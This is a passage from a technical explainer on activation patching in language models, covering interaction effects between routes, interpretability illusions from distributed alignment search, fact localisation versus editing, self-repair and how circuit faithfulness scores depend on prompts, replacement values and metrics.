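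With a language model, the researcher can compute both values in separate runs and combine them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the situation arises for every component of a transformer, because the residual stream always provides a route around that component. The effect is therefore measurable, but it may describe a state that the model never enters. This does no harm in the small model, because the output only adds a and b. But a real model might have an MLP that reads the rhyme from both positions and responds to a mismatch between them in a way it never does on ordinary text.

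Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues limit the problem by using the same alternative input for every path they change. Suppose three components all compute the same thing and a later one takes the average. If all three receive the same alternative input, the average is a value the model would normally produce for that input, but if each receives a different one, the average may not correspond to any input. Using the same alternative input can't prevent mismatches between the paths that change and those that keep the original input.

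### When the effects do not add up

In the small model, the effects of the two routes always add up to the total effect, because the output is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the routes form an OR gate, so that the output is 2 if either a or b is +1, and −2 only if both are −1. Noising either route alone has an effect of 0 and denoising either alone has an effect of 1, while noising or denoising both together has an effect of 1.

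Pearl shows that the total effect of a change always equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of reversing the change. Here, the denoising effect of one route (1) plus the noising effect of the other (0) gives the correct total of 1.

This matters for studies that calculate the indirect effect by subtracting the measured direct effect from the total, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. In the example, denoising gives a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 1, so subtraction would give an indirect effect of 0, even though the route through the newline can restore the answer by itself.

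*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* treats the discrepancy as a quantity to measure:

total = direct + indirect + interaction,

where all the effects start from the corrupted run. In the example, the interaction is −1, because the two routes do the same job. A positive interaction would mean that they work better together than separately.

The indirect object circuit interacts strongly with the model's other heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from a sentence with three different names. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, although the two separate effects sum to 6.19. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, but after the circuit's heads are replaced, they push the model towards the wrong name, and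 replacing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

The size of the interactions depends on how much the prompts differ. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads in GPT-2 small in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With three different names, as in Wang and colleagues' path patching, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15.

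## Patches that succeed through routes the model does not normally use

A patch can produce the expected answer without involving the mechanism that produces it on ordinary text. This can happen when a researcher patches only one direction in an activation:

h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v.

The activation in the current run is h, the activation at the same site in the other run is s, and v is a unit vector. The patch replaces the component of h along v with that of s and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

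Suppose one component's activation has two numbers, h = (c, d). The first, c, is +1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second, d, would affect the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. The model gets its answer by a separate route, which carries r = +1 or −1 around this component, so the output is

y = r + 2d.

The table shows the results of patching values from a prompt with s = (−1, 0) into a prompt with r = 1 and h = (1, 0).

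| What the patch swaps | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| c alone | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| d alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The last patch flips the answer because the two prompts differ in c, and the patch applies that difference to both c and d. It subtracts 1 from each, which gives d a value it never has on ordinary prompts. Swapping the whole activation shows that this component doesn't carry r, but someone who saw only the last patch's output might conclude that it does, because the output is the same as if r had changed.

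Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an almost identical example. They call a direction like c's "causally disconnected", one like d's "dormant", and the misleading result an interpretability illusion.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

Researchers patch single directions because a model may spread one property over many neurons that also do other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training. The researcher decides what the model should output if some variable had the other run's value, and training adjusts the direction v until the patch produces that output as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the more general form described in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), DAS learns a new set of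 coordinates for the activation and can swap several coordinates at once. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new examples on which the patched model gives the intended answer.

In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal at the final "to", training one direction in this MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

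| What the patch swaps | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it.

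The MLP's output weights turn its 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation can't affect the MLP's output. These dimensions correspond to c. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in them, most of the effect disappeared. They also removed the part of the residual stream direction that the name movers' queries ignore, but this hardly changed the effect.

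The most convincing evidence comes from a test in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. DAS still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The neurons in these MLPs reflect much of what the stream contains, so some direction in their activations tracks the feature. The output weights can write in almost any direction, so another direction in the activations can change the model's output.

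Another possible explanation for the table's results is that the MLP contains two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any particular MLP, but they consider it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP of this kind.

### Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

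Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the output weights W of one MLP:

W′ = W + abᵀ.

The vector b responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the vector a pushes the output towards the new answer. If a successful edit showed where the model stores a fact, editing should work best where tracing finds the fact.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fact's tracing effect at a layer predicts how well editing that layer works, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this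 only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In all of these, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in others, and that finding which layers carry a fact is a different problem from choosing which layer to edit.

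Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. They used DAS to find directions in GPT-2 XL that, when patched, changed the model's answers about facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They then proved that for any such patch, there is a ROME-style edit that makes the same change at that token.

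The reverse also holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits had nearly the same effect as changing the activation along one direction, and removing the disconnected part of that direction almost eliminated the effect. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a route through a layer that never stored the fact. This is a good explanation of Hase and colleagues' result, though most of their evidence came from a different model. Opening a new route is fine if the aim is to change the model, but an edit that works this way is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

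### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and say that the results are facts about how networks represent information. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

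Wu and colleagues show this with Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which is the example above with r included in the activation. The activation is (c, d, r) and the output is 2d + r. Both sides agree that (0, 0, 1), which picks out r, is a good direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the original direction.

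However, the 20% comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling restores the patch's full effect. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both become (0, 2, 1)/√5 after their disconnected parts are removed and the results are rescaled. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 dimensions of its activation instead of one.

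Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Their own experiments with DAS often reach much higher accuracy, such as about 85% on a reasoning task in the model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that flipped answers are too strict a measure, because several components usually share a job in a circuit. A component that removes almost half of the logit difference therefore matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

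Wu and colleagues' third objection is to the experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training could probably find many directions that make the model give the other fact's answer but would be unlikely to work for other facts. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but it doesn't apply to the one on names, which used separate test sentences. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS and co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, is also an author of that version.

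The two groups agree about where GPT-2 small stores the information. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, the accuracy was about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP's neurons. It was 11% for the stream before layer 8 and 48% for the output of that layer's attention heads, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of the S-inhibition heads. The two groups still disagree about how easily DAS would mislead someone. A researcher who counted flipped answers would have dismissed the MLP, while one who measured the logit difference would probably have added it to the circuit.

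### Patched activations that no prompt produces

The patch along (1, 1)/√2 works by creating an off-distribution activation. Grant and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid when a patch replaces only part of an activation. Suppose the activations for some class of prompts fill a circle of radius r around a centre. One prompt's activation lies r to the right of the centre and another's lies r above it. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives a point r to the right and r above, at a distance of

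√(r² + r²) = √2 r.

The patched point is outside the circle, even though each of its coordinates is normal for the class. The same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes, because only in such a box is every combination of normal values also normal.

Grant and colleagues found that, in practice, three common methods produced activations that differed from natural ones more than samples of natural activations differed from each other. The methods were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of DAS.

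Some divergence is harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, the output does not change. A model might also use only the sign of a number, so changing it from 5 to 2 has no effect, even if 2 never normally occurs alongside the other values. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural activations leave inactive.

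Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, and three neurons. The network chooses A if any neuron is active. Natural A examples activate the first or second neuron, and the third is inactive for both classes. Adding the average difference between A and B to two B examples makes the network classify both as A. One example activates the first neuron, as a natural A example can, while the other activates only the third. The patch therefore works through a normal pathway on one example and a hidden pathway on the other, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the network's answers alone.

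A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of this network classifies the patched B example as A in some contexts but as a third class, C, in others, including contexts that would not normally lead to C. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing a patch in several and reporting how far it moves activations in directions that can affect the model's output.

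Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter if a researcher only wants to show that a direction can control the output, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally uses that direction.

One possible remedy is to add a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones, measured by comparing each patched activation with the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this divergence without lowering DAS's accuracy. In small artificial tasks, training with the penalty alone found directions that transferred better to new classes. But Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

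### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

A test for hidden pathways is difficult to evaluate because nobody knows where a real model's hidden pathways are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by planting their own pathways. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about, for example, a king, and the other was to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

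Each configuration contains 24 planted units. A unit measures the input to a later MLP along one direction and activates only when the value exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set this threshold just above the highest value on any of their prompts, so the units have no effect on those prompts without an intervention. They can also disable the units. If a patch gives the intended answer with the units enabled but not with them disabled, it succeeded through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

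They first tried to detect these cases by measuring how far the patched activation was from natural ones. Two such measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to the surface formed by nearby ones, had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 on the other task, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores below 0.5 mean that, on the pronoun task, patches that succeeded by the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded by the right one.

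Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can change the answer through the planted units, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The benchmark's design probably contributes to this, because the units switch on just outside the natural range and have strong effects. Still, the result shows that a patched activation can look quite normal and yet work through a hidden pathway.

### Checking what happens downstream

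Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. They record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes in natural runs with the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while keeping every neuron within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears:

score = (lost logit difference) / (typical logit difference in natural runs).

If the patch works through the model's ordinary computation, the score should be close to zero. A high score means the answer depended on neurons with abnormal values.

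The test did well when the planted pathways gave individual neurons abnormal values, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. Liu and Chen call this a sanity check, since the test looks for such values. They also planted harder pathways that spread their signal over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is abnormal. On these, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.94 for "is" or "are" but only 0.54 for pronouns.

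A modified test first moves the later activations towards combinations that occur naturally. This raised the AUROC for the harder pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen2.5-7B's "is" or "are" task. It didn't help on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task, where the AUROC was 0.48. No test in the study reliably detects this kind of pathway.

### How often trained directions use hidden pathways

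DAS used the planted pathways heavily when they were available during training. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. The table includes only pathways that give individual neurons abnormal values.

| Model | Pronouns | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
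| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Training DAS selects whichever route changes the output most easily. According to Liu and Chen, the models' own signal for "is" or "are" is strong, which would explain why DAS relied less on the planted pathways for those words. We therefore can't conclude from high accuracy that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions in which the activations vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, and 76% to 100% of these successes came mainly from planted pathways. This resembles Makelov and colleagues' search in an MLP that the circuit doesn't use. A search that can't reach the model's own mechanism may find another way to produce the answer.

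Penalising abnormal activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS but not restricted DAS. On GPT-2 small's pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of ordinary DAS's successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, at least 92% of successes under the penalty still relied on planted pathways. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

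These shares come from models to which Liu and Chen added pathways, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice. In unmodified models, they measured the share of successful patches with a score above 1, meaning that abnormal neuron values supplied more than a typical natural preference. This share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary DAS. Restricted DAS also showed little sign of the problem in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding only one main direction let it succeed 2,232 times, and none of these successes scored above 1.

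Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. In the choice between "is" and "are", about 30% of restricted DAS's successes scored above 1, whether it excluded one main direction (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). On pronouns, the share was 12% to 14%. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may react to the clamping in ways that inflate the score.

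The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that gives individual neurons abnormal values. In models with planted pathways, the same cut-off detected 80% to 94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons had abnormal values, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was abnormal. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention.

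### Which patches need the most checking

Directions that a researcher trains to change the output are the most at risk of working through routes the model does not normally use, especially inside an MLP or in a search that excludes the most obvious directions. Pushing activations strongly along a direction also carries this risk. Liu and Chen trained DAS on unmodified models, then applied its directions at up to four times the normal strength in models with planted pathways. On pronouns, 31% to 77% of the successes came mainly from pathways that gave individual neurons abnormal values. Grant and colleagues note that some of Lindsey and colleagues' interventions multiply feature values by as much as 15.

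Swapping a whole activation is safer because the model produced the new activation itself, on another prompt. In the unmodified models, none of the successful whole-activation patches scored above 1. But such a patch can still create an abnormal combination of activations across sites, such as a newline and a first line that carry different rhymes.

The simplest check on a trained direction is to also patch the whole component. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the direction patch may be working through a dormant route, though the component might also contain signals that cancel out. Removing the direction's disconnected part helps distinguish a faithful direction from a misleading one, provided the researcher rescales the remainder to length 1. Repeating the search with random weights in the component shows whether the effect depends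 on anything the component learned.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking which components write to them and read from them. Their residual stream direction passed both checks. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Researchers should also train the direction on many varied examples, test it on new ones, and compare its effect with that of a related direction, as the chess study did for pins.

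Suppose DAS found a direction in an MLP's activation at the newline, and patching along it changed the second line's ending from "night" to "appear". Before calling this direction the model's plan, a researcher should check that swapping the MLP's whole activation also changes the rhyme, and that the direction works for rhymes that were not in the couplets used to find it. Repeating the patch while keeping later neurons within their natural ranges would then show whether the new ending depends on abnormal activity in any of them.

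## Patches that miss components the model does use

Patching can show little effect for a component the model relies on. For example, when Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used corrupted sentences with three different names, denoising one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head did. Noising the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, 11% as much, which ranked it twelfth.

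### Copies, partners and opposing effects

If the same information is in several places, a model that loses one copy can read another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows, in an idealised model, that adding one copy can change a decision even if removing any one of several copies doesn't. Suppose a model chooses a rhyme if a score is above zero. The score starts at −2, and each of three positions that hold the rhyme adds 3. Adding one copy raises the score to 1 and changes the decision. With all three copies the score is 7, and removing one leaves 4, so the decision stays the same. Measuring the score would still detect the loss, because the score falls by 3. If the copies were combined by an OR gate, even the score would stay the same until the last copy was removed.

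Other components matter only in combination. GPT-2 small has nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it. Noising ranked all nine among the 26 most important heads, but denoising ranked only one of them in the top 26, at 19th, as one would expect for parts of an AND gate.

Running both noising and denoising tests catches many of these missed components, but not all. Suppose a model gives the right answer if A and B are both on, or if D is on. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. Noising A has no effect because D is still on, and denoising A has no effect because B and D are still off. Only patching A together with another component would reveal A's role.

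A component can also have two large effects that cancel. Kramár and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-12B whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, because later components counteracted them. Effects can also cancel across prompts. If a head raises the score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, so researchers should check the spread of effects as well as the average.

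### Self-repair

Suppose a head adds 3 to the right word's logit directly. When a researcher replaces its output, later components add 2 more than they did before, so the logit falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as self-repair:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2.

The direct effect is the head's output multiplied by the weights the model uses to score the word. Activation patching measures only the total effect, which is 1 here.

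Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small when they removed the three name movers and found that the model could still do the task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this again and found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29 on their sentences, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups were compensating. The drop was smaller than the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, so other components probably made up for part of this second loss.

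The eight heads don't all work as backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of them have about the same effect with or without the name movers. The effect of another rises from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers. One of the two heads that normally lower the right name's score also raises it slightly when the name movers are absent, with its effect going from −1.25 to 0.27.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this did less harm than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done. They had expected it to do at least as much, since later layers would also lose the layer's output.

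In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer but now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

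Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if later components restore 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. But the remaining part can be much smaller, as with the name mover at the start of this section.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, one head at a time, across a million tokens. Many heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect, and the same was true in other models. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to enough to raise the right word's logit above its original value.

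Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

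They traced another part of the repair to a few neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so a researcher can't prevent the repair by switching off a fixed set of them.

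### Is the model reacting to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components are doing what they always do, although the word "repair" suggests that they detect a loss and respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They gradually changed these neurons from their normal values to those for the opposite verdict, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed.

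As the signal weakened, 52 of the 81 later components supported the right verdict more, or opposed it less, and 16 supported it less. These changes were roughly proportional to the drop in the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation. If the components had been switching on in response to damage, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. The study covers only one task, but its results fit Rushing and Nanda's finding that some neurons normally subtract part of an earlier signal.

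*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar opposition between neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, this opposition occurs at about 12.4 layers for a newline token, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". The next layer may therefore partly undo a patch to a single layer's output at the newline of a couplet.

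### Self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the indirect object task. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to cut those heads' direct contribution by 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
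| Fall in logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Normal suppression of the right name | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model restored slightly more than it had lost, so patching these heads together would have suggested that they do nothing useful. Much of the difference between the models comes from heads that normally suppress the right name. They suppress it much more in the smallest model, so that model has more suppression to lose when the name's signal weakens.

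Large models may therefore show less self-repair than GPT-2 small. But the Pythia result covers only one task, and McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Finding what a single patch misses

The most direct remedy is to patch several components at once, but n components have 2ⁿ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Testing only pairs of heads takes 10,296 patches, which is manageable for a small model but misses groups of three or more heads that have an effect only when patched together.

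Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed by starting from components already known to matter. They measure the effect of every other head with those components present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effects grow. This takes two patched runs per head for each prompt. It separated the eight backup heads from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. But a researcher must already know which components to remove. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. In tests on several mechanisms, the method's rankings also correlated only weakly with how much repair each head provided (0.12 on average).

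Another option is to patch large blocks and then search inside the ones that have an effect. Patching larger blocks locates the computation less precisely, and it can also show no effect when the effects of the components inside a block cancel out. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains several heads that raise the correct name's score and one that strongly lowers it, so patching the whole layer could hide all of them.

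If a researcher patches the residual stream at the newline in only one layer, attention heads in later layers can copy the original rhyme from "fright" back into that position. Patching the newline at every layer prevents this, but it doesn't show which layer matters, and later positions can still read the rhyme directly from "fright".

Measuring direct effects avoids self-repair, but it works only for components at the position where the model predicts the word. A head at the newline has no direct effect on the last word of the next line, because other heads have to carry its information there. Researchers can then use path patching or hold the alternative route at fixed values. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation step and advise against replacing activations with zeros, because that changes the length of the residual stream vector more than other replacements do.

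### How large an effect a null result can exclude

A null result is more useful if it comes with an upper limit. For an average effect measured on n pairs of prompts, with standard deviation s, an approximate 95% limit is

largest plausible effect ≈ |average effect| + 1.96 s/√n.

Suppose a patch changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The upper 95% confidence limit on the true average effect is about 0.08 logits with 200 pairs and 0.23 with 20. Counting changed answers is less sensitive. If no answers change in 200 trials, the true rate of change is probably below 1.5%. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, so a patch could still lower the difference by 3 on a typical sentence without changing the answer.

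The limit also depends on how much the patch changed the signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Replacing 3 with 1 fully reverses the signal, and replacing it with 0 changes it 1.5 times as much. Replacing it with 2.8, taken from a random prompt, changes it only a tenth as much as a full reversal. If the effect is proportional to the change, showing that this last patch has an effect of at most 0.08 logits rules out only effects above 0.8 logits for a full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from random prompts changes the signal by amounts that vary between prompts and that the researcher doesn't choose.

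Even a strong patch puts an upper bound only on a component's total effect. If later components make up for 70% of what is lost when a head is patched, a head with a total effect of 0.08 could still have a direct contribution of about 0.27. The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompts and patches tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a patching score as an average over a specified population of tests.

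Kramár and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the largest effect that a search could have missed, at a chosen level of confidence. They patch random subsets of the components that the search left out, then calculate the limit by comparing the average effects of subsets with and without each component. This takes far less compute than patching every component separately. But it assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable when components can compensate for each other or work only together.

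## How far a located circuit depends on prompts, replacement values and scores

To claim that a circuit carries out a task is to claim that a researcher can replace the rest of the model without changing the answer much. The test keeps the circuit's connections live, so that they carry what the model computes from the clean prompt, and replaces the signals on all the others. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, write the input to each component v as

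input to v = Σᵤ [i·zᵤ + (1 − i)·z′ᵤ].

The sum covers every earlier component u, whose output is zᵤ on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ on the corrupted prompt. The switch i is 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

Faithfulness measures how close the result comes to the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gave 87% for their indirect object circuit. Lasy and colleagues instead use the formula for the effect of a patch, with the circuit's score in place of the patched one:

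faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

On the sentences about John and Mary at the shops, the full model scores 3.337 and −3.202. A circuit that scored 2.5 (a made-up figure) would be 75% faithful by Wang and colleagues' formula and 87% faithful by the other. Lasy and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, so this one could pass or fail depending on the formula.

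### What replaces the rest of the model

The replacement values also matter. Suppose a circuit adds 2r to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1 + 0.5r, where r is +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The table uses Wang and colleagues' formula.

| Replacement for the rest | What the rest adds | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 100% |
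| Zeros | 0 | 2 | 57% |
| Average over both prompts | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| Values from the corrupted prompt | 0.5 | 2.5 | 71% |

Replacing activations with zeros removes everything the rest of the model contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. The other two replacements keep that part and change only what varies between prompts.

Zhang and Nanda had shown that the choice of corruption and metric changes the results of activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a wider range of choices in how circuits are scored. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the indirect object circuit. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised its score substantially. When they also kept the circuit's token positions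 separate, the median score was well over 100%, although this version comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages clearly lowered the score when they replaced whole components, but not clearly when they replaced connections. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

The percentage of the full model's score that a circuit recovers also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 70%, while averaging the two percentages (50% and 150%) gives 100%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging the percentages.

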